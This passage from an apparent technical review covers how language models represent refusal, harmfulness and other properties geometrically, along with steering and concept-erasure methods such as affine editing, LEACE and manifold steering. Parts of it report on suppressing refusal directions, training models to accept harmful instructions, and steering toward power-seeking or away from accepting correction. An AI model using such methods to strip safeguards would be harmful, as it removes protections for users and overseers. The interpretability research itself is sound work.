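They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if deleting either one doesn't change the activation's cosine similarity with the other at any layer. By penalising such changes during the search, they found several directions that were nearly independent of each other and of the difference in means. Each affected refusal more than random vectors did, although the directions found later had weaker effects. Changes to the prompt could also weaken the first of these directions, so it can be influenced without editing the activations.

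Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms produce refusal, but their definition of independence doesn't require separate mechanisms. Suppose the activation in the example also has a large third entry, so that h = (1, 1, 10), the next layer copies nothing, and refusal depends on the sum of the first two entries. Deleting either direction then changes the activation's cosine similarity with the other only from 0.0990 to 0.0995, so the two directions are very close to representationally independent, even though both affect refusal through the same sum. The researchers also trained every direction on the same target replies, which they acknowledge may have limited the search's ability to find fully distinct mechanisms.

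### Different reasons to refuse

Models also decline requests for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 sets of prompts, including hate speech, questions too incomplete to answer and tasks the model cannot perform. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

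These values are far above what random vectors would give, but part of the similarity may come from the method. Ten of the 11 directions were computed against the same pool of harmless prompts, and a shared starting point makes differences more alike, as it does for word pairs that share a word.

Adding the directions is a better test of whether they do the same thing. Joad and colleagues assembled 100 prompts that a model should refuse and 100 that it should answer, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. The table gives the share refused after steering, with prompts that deserved refusal first and harmless prompts second:

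| Direction added | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% |
| Help with crime | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 97% / 100% |
| Tasks the model cannot perform | 98% / 97% | 92% / 90% | 97% / 100% |
| Incomplete questions | 92% / 94% | 65% / 70% | 50% / 47% |

Joad and colleagues describe the directions as a shared one-dimensional control because nearly all of them increased both kinds of refusal together, but the direction for incomplete questions had almost no effect on Qwen. Refusal rates near 100% can also make differences in strength hard to see, and the directions for refusals unrelated to safety took effect somewhat more gradually.

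The directions differed more in how they made the model refuse. The direction computed from prompts that treat the model as a person made it stress that it isn't human, and the direction for incomplete questions made it briefly express confusion. Sparse autoencoders showed a similar division, with a small core of latents shared by all kinds of refusal and many others specific to a style or subject. A simple explanation is that each vector has one component that triggers refusal, while the rest affects the wording.

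But that common component doesn't account for every refusal. When Joad and colleagues suppressed a direction computed from safety refusals, the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the prompts in sets unrelated to safety.

Refusal vectors also share a component across types of input. In *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026), one main component accounted for about 80% of the variance in refusal vectors from seven input modalities. A second component reflected the modality.

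### Judging harm and declining

Separating harmfulness from refusal requires cases where a model answers a harmful instruction or refuses a harmless one. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used both kinds in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They studied Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B at two positions, the last token of the instruction and the last template token before the reply.

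At each position, they averaged the activations for refused harmful instructions and for answered harmless ones. They then checked which average the exceptions resembled more:

| Exception | At the last instruction token | At the last template token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Refused harmful | Answered harmless |
| Harmless but refused | Answered harmless | Refused harmful |

The activations therefore grouped mainly by harmfulness at the first position and by refusal at the second, although in Llama 2 the grouping by refusal appeared only in later layers. However, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that activations for harmless prompts the model refused overlapped with those for prompts it answered, so the grouping by refusal may not hold for every model and layer.

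Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. The average cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction at its best layer made Llama 3 refuse harmless instructions, 94% of the time for the harmfulness direction and 100% for the refusal direction. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

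In the most informative experiment, Zhao and colleagues followed each instruction with a question about whether it could cause harm. The model was to answer "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no, which reversed the usual link between harm and refusal. For a harmless instruction, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". A vector that only encouraged refusal should have made "No" more likely, so the direction must affect something other than refusal.

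Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No". Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that the direction doesn't change the model's judgement of harm. But it may have changed that judgement while also making the word "No" more likely, which would hide the change. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the harmfulness direction than about the refusal direction.

Harmfulness also remained readable when refusal failed. After Zhao and colleagues trained the models to accept harmful instructions, the harmfulness reading barely changed. Used as a detector on Qwen2, this reading caught 75% of persuasively worded harmful prompts that the model had failed to refuse, while Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe requests, caught 17.8%. Llama Guard 3 did better on harmful requests placed inside specially written templates, catching 91.4% compared with 53.5% for the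 harmfulness reading.

Later studies mostly support separating harmfulness from refusal. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found the two "partially distinct" over whole conversations, and harmfulness was easier to detect consistently. In *HARC* (2026), the similarity between the two directions varied with depth, and they differed most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. A single average similarity, such as 0.1, can hide this variation.

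The link from harmfulness to refusal also differs between models. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The change in activations that accompanied refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harmfulness direction at every layer. When the harmfulness direction was added at layer 10, the effect faded before the output, whereas a similar intervention in Llama 3 had produced refusals.

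A more serious limitation is that a harmfulness direction computed at the last instruction token can partly reflect how the instructions end, for example if one set ends with a full stop more often than the other. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) computed a direction at this position for models from 75 training runs, and in 71 of them the identity of the last token explained the readings.

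After the researchers removed the average effect of each final token, readings from models trained in the same way still had a corrected correlation of 0.74, about the same as for the refusal direction. There is also no obvious reason why a vector for punctuation would change a model's answer about whether a prompt is harmful. But studies that rely only on readings at the final token need harmful and harmless instructions with matching endings.

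### Sufficient, unique or computed along one line

The claim that refusal is "a single direction" combines three claims. The first is that changing activations along one direction is enough to change the behaviour. The evidence is strong, since Arditi and colleagues showed this in 13 models and later researchers obtained similar results in others. The change can still be imprecise, because a vector that makes a model refuse more harmful requests can make it refuse harmless ones too.

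The second claim, that only one direction changes refusal, is false. Directions throughout a cone change it, and so do vectors computed from different kinds of refusal. In Llama 3, a harmfulness direction that differs from the refusal direction works almost as well.

Steering shows which changes affect the output, not how the model normally reaches its decision, so it is harder to establish whether the model itself computes refusal along one direction. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) investigated this in OLMo-3 7B by copying parts of the activation from one request to the other in 42 matched pairs and measuring how much the model's moral judgement and refusal changed.

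The copied parts came from a three-dimensional subspace that represents moral content. Copying more of this subspace kept increasing the effect on moral judgement, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about what a single harmfulness direction produced. About three-quarters of the information that influenced refusal lay outside this subspace. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, refusal seemed to depend on moral content more broadly.

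These results are evidence against the model computing refusal entirely along a single direction. The model could still combine harmfulness and other information into one final refusal score, which would also explain why so many different vectors can cause a refusal, but none of these experiments establishes that such a score exists.

If refusal is nearly one-dimensional, training may be the reason. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) links nearly one-dimensional refusal to training data in which most refusals begin with the same few tokens. Training on such data pushes activations in similar directions, while more varied openings can spread the change over more dimensions. The number of refusal directions may therefore depend on how developers train a model to refuse, as well as on the nature of refusal itself.

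## Affine representations: where "none of the property" lies

If an activation is a plain sum of feature vectors, x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, then the zero vector represents a text with none of the features, and a researcher can remove one feature by setting the activation's component along its direction to zero. Neither conclusion holds if the model adds the same constant vector to every activation. Representing the four statements about Paris and Rome required such a constant, (1, 0, −1), and real models have much larger ones.

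### How far activations lie from zero

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) computes the average activation of each of the 1,000 most common tokens in web text, then averages those to find their centre. The centre's distance from zero grows from 35 to 379 across the layers of GPT-2, and from 25 to 424 across the layers of Gemma-2. At GPT-2's last layer, a token's average is 0.3 times as far from the centre as the centre is from zero. This ratio is about 0.8 in GPT-2's early and middle layers and 0.6 to 0.7 in Gemma-2's deeper layers.

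Part of this offset works as a constant that the model needs. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found two entries in LLaMA-2 7B's activations that average about 2,560 and −1,510 at the first token, while the median entry has a size of about 0.2. The same two entries are huge at the first full stop or line break, and they vary little from text to text. Setting these four values to zero in one layer reduced average accuracy on five sets of questions from 68.95% to 36.75% and made the model's perplexity on ordinary text infinite. Setting them to their means left accuracy at 68.94% and perplexity unchanged at 5.47. Zeroing the same number of ordinary entries did no harm. These values are an extreme case, but they show that setting part of an activation to zero can be a drastic change.

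### The affine decomposition

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, replace zero with a reference point h₀, an activation at which the property has a known level. They split the displacement from h₀ into a part along the steering vector v and a part u at right angles to it:

h = h₀ + αv + u, with α = v·(h − h₀) / ‖v‖²

The level α is an affine function of h because it equals a linear term, v·h/‖v‖², minus a constant, v·h₀/‖v‖². The linear account is the special case in which the constant is zero. This happens whenever the offset h₀ is at right angles to v, so such an offset does not affect α.

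Let m₀ be the average activation on texts without the property and m₁ the average on texts with it. If h₀ = m₀ and v = m₁ − m₀, then α averages 0 on texts without the property and 1 on texts with it. To give an activation a chosen level α\*, Marshall and colleagues remove its component along v, put the component of m₀ in its place, and add α\*v:

h′ = h − proj(h) + proj(m₀) + α\*v

This edit, called affine concept editing, gives the same result as h + (α\* − α)v, so it still moves the activation along v, but by a different distance for each input.

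*Representation Surgery* (2024) treats erasing and steering as affine functions of the form Wh + b. Adding a fixed vector keeps W as the identity and changes only b. Projecting to zero changes W and leaves b at zero, while affine concept editing changes both.

### Editing formality

Suppose that v is the difference in means between formal and informal texts. Along its direction, informal texts average 6 and formal texts average 10, so v has length 4. The table shows where each edit moves an activation that starts at 9 and one that starts at 6:

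| Edit | From 9 | From 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Add v | 13 | 10 |
| Project to zero | 0 | 0 |
| Project to zero, then add v | 4 | 4 |
| Project to the informal mean | 6 | 6 |
| Project to the informal mean, then add v | 10 | 10 |

Adding v moves the average informal text to the formal average. But it moves the text at 9, which was already fairly formal, to 13, so a steering strength that suits one input overshoots on another.

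Projection to zero removes the difference between the two inputs, but it leaves both 6 units below the average informal text. That is one and a half times the distance between the two classes, and the model may rarely produce such activations without intervention. Adding v afterwards only brings them to 4, still less formal than the average informal text. If informal texts had averaged 0 and formal texts 4, projecting to zero would have been the same edit as projecting to the informal mean. Projection to zero can therefore work well in one model and badly in another.

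The affine edit also has the drawback of discarding the 3-unit difference between the two inputs, which fixed addition keeps. Marshall and colleagues point out that a researcher who only wants to push the model towards a behaviour may prefer fixed addition. Fixed addition also changes informal activations less than any other edit that moves their average to m₁, since the average squared change can't be smaller than the square of the average change.

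### The comparison on ten models

Marshall and colleagues tested these edits on refusal in ten open models. With fixed addition, the outcome at a given strength still depended on the prompt. The affine edit reduced that dependence, as expected from the arithmetic. One of the models was recurrent, which means it carries a running state from token to token instead of using attention. Projection to zero made this model produce nonsense, but its text stayed coherent under the affine edit. The researchers inspected the activations and found that projection to zero was too strong an intervention in the recurrent model but not in Llama 2. This would be expected if the reference class lies far from zero along v in the recurrent model and close to zero in Llama 2.

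The incoherence occurred in only one of the ten models, but projection to zero also failed in the Gemma-3 transformers in Karvonen and Marks's hiring study.

The affine edit didn't completely remove the dependence on the prompt, and in some models no method controlled the behaviour well. The best values of α\* lay slightly outside the theory's range of 0 to 1. Marshall and colleagues suggest that their vectors may be inaccurate or that the projection may leave some information behind. They chose the layer by inspecting results. They tested only refusal, so the comparison doesn't show how much the constant matters for other properties.

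### Mean-centring

Some properties have no natural opposite. A researcher can collect fantasy stories, for example, but it isn't clear what to subtract from them. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, write each activation in such a dataset as

h = αf + b + noise

where f is the representation vector of the property and b is an offset that all activations share. Over many examples the noise averages out, which leaves αf + b. If αf = (4, 0) and b = (0, 30), the average is (4, 30), whose cosine similarity with f is only 0.13. Steering with it would mostly add more of the offset. Mean-centring subtracts the average activation on a sample of the model's training data, which is approximately b, and so recovers a vector close to (4, 0).

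Jorgensen and colleagues averaged GPT-2 XL's activations on fantasy, science fiction and sports stories, then found the tokens whose unembedding vectors had the largest dot products with each average. Without centring, the top five tokens were the same for all three genres: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". With centring, the top five included "magical" for fantasy, "interstellar" for science fiction and "victorious" for sports.

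Centring also improved steering. In GPT-J, Jorgensen and colleagues averaged activations from prompts containing worked examples of a task, such as naming a country's capital, and added the result to the activations for prompts without examples. At layer 15, average accuracy over six tasks was 29.2% with the uncentred vector and 45.7% with the centred one. Most of the gain came from naming capitals and translating English words into French. But centring didn't help at every layer, and the size of a layer's offset didn't seem to predict how much centring helped, so the offset may not fully explain the improvement.

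A difference in means needs no centring, because b is part of both averages and cancels. For the same reason, steering by adding a difference in means doesn't depend on zero meaning that the property is absent. Only projection to zero depends on that.

Mean-centring doesn't locate "none of the property" either, because ordinary text has most properties to some degree. If ordinary text averaged 7 on the formality scale, the centred vector for formal texts would have a length of 3 along that direction instead of 4.

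### The erasure theorem

After projection to zero or to the informal mean, formal and informal texts have the same average activation. *LEACE* (2023) proves that equal averages are necessary and sufficient to hide a property from linear probes, meaning that no linear probe Wh + b has a lower average loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss. A loss is convex if the loss on an average prediction is never higher than the average of the losses, as with squared error and the cross-entropy used in logistic regression.

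The proof that equal means hide the property takes three steps:

1. By convexity, a probe's average loss on a class is at least the loss on its average prediction for that class.
2. Because the probe is linear, that average prediction is Wm + b, where m is the class mean.
3. If all classes have the same m, always guessing Wm + b does at least as well as the probe.

For the converse, suppose that the means differ and that a share p of the texts have the property. Start with the best constant guess under cross-entropy and add a small multiple ε of v·(h − m), where m is now the mean of all the activations. To first order, the average loss changes by

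−ε p(1 − p)‖v‖²

which is negative unless v is zero. A probe that uses the activation therefore beats the constant guess whenever the means differ. In the formality example with equal numbers of both kinds of text, the change is −4ε.

A property that is "hidden" in this sense may still be detectable. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that even when the class means are equal, a linear score can be informative under AUROC, which measures ranking instead of average loss. Suppose that, along some other direction, every informal text lies at 8, while 80% of formal texts lie at 9 and the other 20% at 4. Both classes average 8, but a cut-off at 8.5 classifies all the informal texts and 80% of the formal ones correctly.

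### Erasing with the smallest change

Projection to any fixed point along v makes the class means equal, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer one point over another, but some points change the activations more than others. If half the texts are formal and we ignore variation within each class, moving every text to 0 gives an average squared change of (6² + 10²)/2 = 68. Moving them to 6 gives 8, and moving them to the overall mean, 8, gives 4.

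LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the affine edit that makes the means equal with the smallest average squared change. For a property with two values, the paper's formula simplifies to

h′ = h − [w·(h − m)] v, with w = Σ⁻¹v / (vᵀΣ⁻¹v)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The edit measures the property with a probe vector, w, and removes it along the representation vector, v.

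To see why LEACE uses two vectors, suppose that v = (4, 0), m = (8, 0), and the second entry tracks sentence length. On average, the first entry rises by half a unit for each extra unit in the second. For a text at (9, 2), sentence length alone predicts a first entry of 9, so LEACE leaves the text unchanged. Setting its first entry to 8 would remove variation that comes from sentence length.

*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that ordinary projection to zero is the optimal way to erase a concept if activations have zero mean and identity covariance. It also extends the idea to switching a concept for its opposite, by using reflection instead of projection. Reflection through zero would send the text at 9 to −9, while reflection through the overall mean of 8 would send it to 7.

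They compared the two kinds of reflection in Llama-2-7B-chat, steering from toxicity towards helpfulness. At the highest strength, well beyond an exact reflection, the model's average score for expressing unrelated concepts such as creativity fell from 8.46 to 3.11 out of 10 when the edit ignored the mean and covariance, but was 8.47 when the edit accounted for them. Toxicity hardly fell with either edit, from 0.371 to 0.346 at best, so correcting for the mean and covariance did more to protect unrelated concepts than to improve control over toxicity. A third edit, which maps toxicity onto helpfulness but not the reverse, reduced toxicity to 0.281.

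*LEACE* provides similar evidence by erasing parts of speech, such as noun and verb, at every layer. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the loss on ordinary text from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it unchanged. An older method, which has no constant and doesn't adjust for correlations between features, raised the loss to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 from word frequencies alone. A researcher using the older method would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech. Because the methods differ in both respects, the comparison doesn't show how much of the extra damage comes from projecting to zero.

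Subgroup averages can also differ when the overall averages are equal. For example, men and women can have the same average activation across a whole dataset while male and female nurses still have different ones. When *LEACE* erased gender from BERT's activations on online biographies, the gender gap in a profession classifier's decisions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. After the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited activations, the gap rose to 0.158.

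The theorem also doesn't cover non-linear readouts, and a transformer's later layers are non-linear. In preliminary experiments by Marshall and colleagues, LEACE was no better than their simpler edit at making refusal less dependent on the prompt, and it often made control worse. The smallest change in activations doesn't necessarily give the best control over the output.

### What changes in the linear hypothesis

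An affine account keeps most of the linear hypothesis. Features still correspond to directions and can still overlap in superposition, but the activation now equals b + x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. Yao and colleagues show that the feature strengths in this formula stay the same when the coordinates of activation space shift as well as stretch or rotate, provided that b shifts too. Linear probes usually include a constant, so experiments with them were already tests of the affine version.

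In an affine representation, features have no natural zero. A text with a formality value of 10 is 4 units more formal than one at 6, but it isn't 10/6 times as formal, just as 20 °C isn't twice as hot as 10 °C. Cosine similarities between raw activations also become hard to interpret. The activations (30, 4) and (30, −4) have a cosine similarity of 0.97, but subtracting their mean, (30, 0), leaves vectors that point in opposite directions.

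RMSNorm scales each activation by its length, measured from the zero vector, but a property need not be absent at zero. The point where it is absent may also differ between tokens. Adler and colleagues found that a token's identity explains about 90% of the variance in activations at GPT-2's input and about 25% by layer 11, when every dimension is weighted equally. A reference point averaged over many tokens may therefore be wrong for most of them, especially in early layers.

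## Features that need more than one dimension

An affine account adds a constant to the linear one, but it still describes a property by a single number, the activation's position along a line. Days of the week don't fit on a line because they form a cycle. Placing them in order along a line puts two neighbouring days, such as Sunday and Monday, at opposite ends.

### When a feature can't be split

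Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a feature as a function f that gives a list of numbers for each input on which the feature is active. A list of two numbers takes up a plane in activation space, but so do two unrelated one-dimensional features, so the definition has to tell these cases apart. It counts a feature as reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts a and b that meet at least one of two conditions:

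- Separable: a and b are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The latitude and longitude of a place are an example.
- Mixture: for some of the inputs b is always zero, and the remaining inputs occupy a separate region. Breeds of dog are an example if each breed has its own number, since a poodle scores zero for every other breed.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift achieves either.

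Real activations rarely meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues turn each one into a score. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between a and b over all rotations, where zero means that the parts are independent. The mixture index is the largest share of active inputs that lie close to a single flat boundary:

M = max P( |v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²] )

The maximum is over all vectors v and constants c, and ε is 0.1. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

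If seven equally common days are evenly spaced on a circle, their two coordinates are never independent, however the circle is turned, because a day's horizontal coordinate leaves at most two possible vertical ones. No straight line passes near more than two of the days, so the mixture index is 2/7, or 29%. If each day instead had its own number, as in the dog breed example, any one of those numbers would be zero for six of the seven days, and the index would be 6/7, or 86%.

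The two-dimensional truth subspace of Bürger and colleagues is reducible by this standard if the data contain equal numbers of true and false, affirmative and negated statements, because τ and τp are then independent. With different proportions, they might not be independent. The definition is purely statistical, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't show whether a model treats the feature as a unit.

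### Circles for days and months

Engels and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search for irreducible features. An autoencoder is more likely to learn many latents that each cover a short stretch of a circle than two that reconstruct the whole circle, because those two would both have to be active on nearly every input, which the training objective discourages. Neighbouring latents will then have similar vectors, so the researchers grouped the vectors by cosine similarity, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results along their main axes of variation.

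In GPT-2 small, the groups for days of the week, months and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle. In Mistral 7B, the groups for days and months did too. Engels and colleagues first spotted the GPT-2 circles by eye, but the two indices also ranked them high, at 9th, 28th and 15th among 1,000 groups. Few of the other groups had an obvious interpretation. The researchers don't know whether such features are rare, whether they have more than two dimensions, or whether the method missed them.

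They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 day questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 answered 8 and 10, about as many as guessing would get, so a model can have the circles without being able to calculate with them.

For the intervention, they trained a linear probe to map the activation at the word "Monday" to that day's point on a circle, (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7) for day number k. They then replaced that point with another day's and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts. If the model calculates with the circle, moving Monday to Thursday should change the answer to "Two days from Monday is" from Wednesday to Saturday. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, changing the point had almost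 the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about the other day. The effect fell off around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the end of the prompt.

The circle intervention also usually worked better than replacing the activation's five main components, but the comparison is uneven because only the circle intervention removed other traces of the original day. The experiment still shows that two numbers are enough to set which day the model counts from.

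When the researchers moved the point to different positions inside and outside the circle in Mistral 7B, the answer depended on the point's angle. The model also placed intermediate times between days, with "very early on Monday" closer to Sunday than plain "Monday" was, and "very late on Monday" closer to Tuesday. For interventions at layer 8, a plane taken from the autoencoder at that layer worked nearly as well as one found by a probe. At layer 6, the same autoencoder plane worked much better than the layer-8 probe's plane. It made the new answer's score exceed the original's by 2.32 on average, while the probe's plane left the two scores almost equal.

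### Helices, layers and polytopes

A helix can represent both a number's size and its last digit. If a helix made one turn for every ten numbers, 12 and 22 would sit at the same angle but at different heights. Lee and colleagues list helical or spiral representations of the numbers used in two-digit addition in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, and one of the periodic table in Llama 3 70B. A helix may be partly reducible, since knowing a number's approximate size barely helps predict its last digit. It could then be the sum of a line for size and a circle for the last digit.

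Recurrent networks provide a stranger case. According to Lee and colleagues, Csordás and others found that GRUs, a kind of recurrent network, represent a token's position in a sequence by concentric layers, like those of an onion. To see how such a code could work, suppose that a network stores two tokens, a and b, each either +1 or −1, in one number:

h = 10a + b

| First token, a | Second token, b | h |
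|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −11 |
| −1 | +1 | −9 |
| +1 | −1 | 9 |
| +1 | +1 | 11 |

A linear probe can recover the first token from the sign of h, but not the second, because the values for b = −1 and b = +1 alternate along the line. To recover the second, a decoder has to identify the first token, subtract its contribution from h, and then read what remains.

Categories such as "mammal" have no order or size. Park, Choe and colleagues represent them as polytopes, shapes with corners and flat sides such as triangles and tetrahedra. They also report that levels of a hierarchy are orthogonal, though random vectors produce the same pattern. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* builds categories from attributes instead. Each attribute has a direction and a threshold, and a category is the region where all its attributes exceed their thresholds. "Bird" might require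 flying, feathers and eggs, and "eagle" adds hunting, so its region is a smaller one inside the region for "bird". If the attribute directions are linearly independent, a single shift of the activations sets every threshold to zero, so this account is affine too.

A polytope that spans several dimensions can still be reducible. If each corner represents one of several mutually exclusive categories, the polytope is a mixture of one-dimensional features, as in the dog-breed example.

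### Steering on a circle

Suppose the seven days lie on a circle of radius 1, each 51.4° from the next, with Monday at (1, 0). Thursday is at 154.3°, or (−0.90, 0.43), so the vector from Monday to Thursday is v = (−1.90, 0.43). Adding half of v to Monday gives (0.05, 0.22). This point is 0.22 from the centre and does not represent any day.

Adding all of v does reach Thursday, but only from Monday:

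| Starting day | Distance from centre after adding v | Nearest day | Three days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | Thursday | Thursday |
| Tuesday | 1.76 | Thursday | Friday |
| Thursday | 2.93 | Thursday | Sunday |
| Sunday | 1.32 | Friday | Wednesday |

Rotating the plane by 154.3° moves every day of the week forward by three. A rotation is a linear map, Wh, so a model can do calendar arithmetic linearly, but a researcher can't reproduce the rotation by adding a fixed vector. The seven starting points average to the centre of the circle, and so do the seven destinations, so a vector that worked for every day would have to be zero.

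Steering towards one day is still possible. Adding three times Thursday's vector makes Thursday the nearest day from every starting point. Probes also work, since the dot product with Monday's vector is 1 for Monday and at most 0.62 for any other day. A researcher who tested only steering and probes would find a good direction for each day but no sign that the days lie on a circle.

### Following the curve

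In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared straight and curved paths in Llama 3.1 8B. They used simple additions with days, months, letters and ages, such as "What is four days after Monday?" They averaged the activations at layer 28 for each possible answer, then fitted a smooth curve, the manifold in the title, through the averages.

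To steer from one answer to another, they replaced the activation with each of 50 points along either the straight line between the two averages or the curve. Both paths start and end at the same points, so they differ only in between. Along the curve, probability moved through the answers in order, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, it jumped between answers that weren't neighbours, and unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single answer.

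To measure how unnatural the outputs were, the researchers fitted a second curve to the model's output distributions without steering. For each steered distribution p, they found its distance from the nearest distribution q on that curve,

−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

which is zero when the two are identical, and added up these distances along the path. They also checked whether answers that are far apart in activation space are far apart on the output curve:

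| Task | Deviation, straight path | Deviation, curved path | Correlation with output distances, straight | Correlation with output distances, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.71 | 0.999 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.36 | 0.999 |

On average, the curved path reduced the deviation by a factor of 2.8. Wurgaft and colleagues also worked in reverse, searching for activations that would make the outputs change in natural order. The paths they found matched the activation curve better than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.77 versus 0.42 for days and 0.47 versus 0.24 for ages. The search targeted only the outputs, so this result is good evidence that the curve matters to later layers.

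A flat circle doesn't fully explain the jumps. At the midpoint between Monday and Thursday in the example above, Tuesday and Wednesday are each 0.81 away, while Monday and Thursday are each 0.97 away. A model that read the day from a flat circle should therefore favour Tuesday and Wednesday there, if only weakly. The jumps suggest that the real curve also bends through other dimensions, which move Tuesday and Wednesday further from the straight line between Monday and Thursday. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah had similarly suggested that components that look like noise around a clean circle may be needed to keep neighbouring points apart.

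The approach also worked on surfaces. Wurgaft and colleagues gave the model random walks on a 5 × 5 grid of arbitrary words, and the model learned the grid's layout from them. Steering along a surface fitted to the activations could change either the horizontal or the vertical position while leaving the other nearly the same.

In all these tasks, the researchers knew the order of the answers in advance, and each answer was a single token. They list refusal and sycophancy among the concepts still to be tested. Nobody knows whether the points between refusing and complying have a correct order, or what it would be.

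### Side effects of a straight path

A straight path can also change a property that the researcher meant to keep fixed. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations traced a curve.

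Linear probes identified a list's mean from nine possible values with 87% to 99% accuracy, depending on the layer. However, a probe trained on two neighbouring means worked only on other nearby means. To steer from 300 to 500, Sarfati and colleagues added half the difference between the average activations for 700 and 300. This raised the mean of the predictions but made them much more spread out. Steering along the curve kept the spread much closer to its original value.

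Steering at the last layer, as they did, needn't cause this side effect. Adding half the difference there averages the log-probabilities of the two predictions, up to a constant. If the predictions were normal distributions with means of 300 and 700 and a standard deviation of 100, the result would be a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and the same standard deviation. The extra spread therefore probably arises because the model's predictions aren't exactly normal. For example, if they give too much probability to numbers far from the mean, the average will be too flat.

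### Curved steering of behaviour

In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) tried steering along curved paths for behaviours closer to those researchers usually steer. Their method maps each activation to new coordinates that include squares or cubes of the original ones, adds a difference in means in those coordinates, and approximately maps the result back. It also restores any part of the activation the new coordinates missed. They tested four behaviours with two-option questions and four traits with written answers that another model scored out of 100.

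| Behaviour or trait | Llama-3.2-1B, curved | Llama-3.2-1B, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Phi-3.5-mini, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47% | 16% | 14.9% | 2.9% |
| Wealth-seeking | 28% | 15% | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| Self-awareness | 24% | 14% | 25.4% | 0.6% |
| Accepting correction | 17% | 21% | 93.4% | 2.1% |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
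| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |

The figures are increases over the unsteered model. Curved steering won only 10 of the 16 comparisons, with five losses and one tie, despite the abstract's claim that it "consistently outperforms" linear steering. Linear steering hardly affected the four behaviours in Phi-3.5-mini, possibly because the chosen layer suited it badly.

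Raval and colleagues attribute the gains to curvature. As evidence, they trained a network to compress the activations, then divided the shortest distance between two points along the learned surface by the straight-line distance between their compressed codes. The ratios were often well above 1, but a flat surface can also give ratios above 1. For example, if the network decoded each code by doubling it, the surface would be flat and every ratio would be 2. Their tests on artificial data are more convincing because they set the curvature themselves. Straight and curved steering performed about equally at low curvature, and straight steering became much worse at high curvature.

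### Does a circle refute linearity?

Olah's reply to Engels and colleagues was that a circle of days can still be a linear representation. The definition in "Toy Models of Superposition", which he had helped write, combined two claims: that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly. Anthropic's update keeps only the second, which has two parts:

- Composition as addition: when several features are present, the activation is the sum of their vectors.
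- Intensity as scaling: a stronger feature has a longer vector in the same direction.

Engels and colleagues write the same idea as

h = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

where each fᵢ is now a list of numbers and each Vᵢ is a matrix whose columns span the feature's subspace. If every list has one entry, this is the original formula. Superposition carries over too, with nearly orthogonal subspaces in place of nearly orthogonal directions. Engels and colleagues accept that their circles are linear in this sense, and say that their title refers only to the number of dimensions. Yao and colleagues also treat the two questions as separate, since any invertible linear map turns lines into lines and planes into planes.

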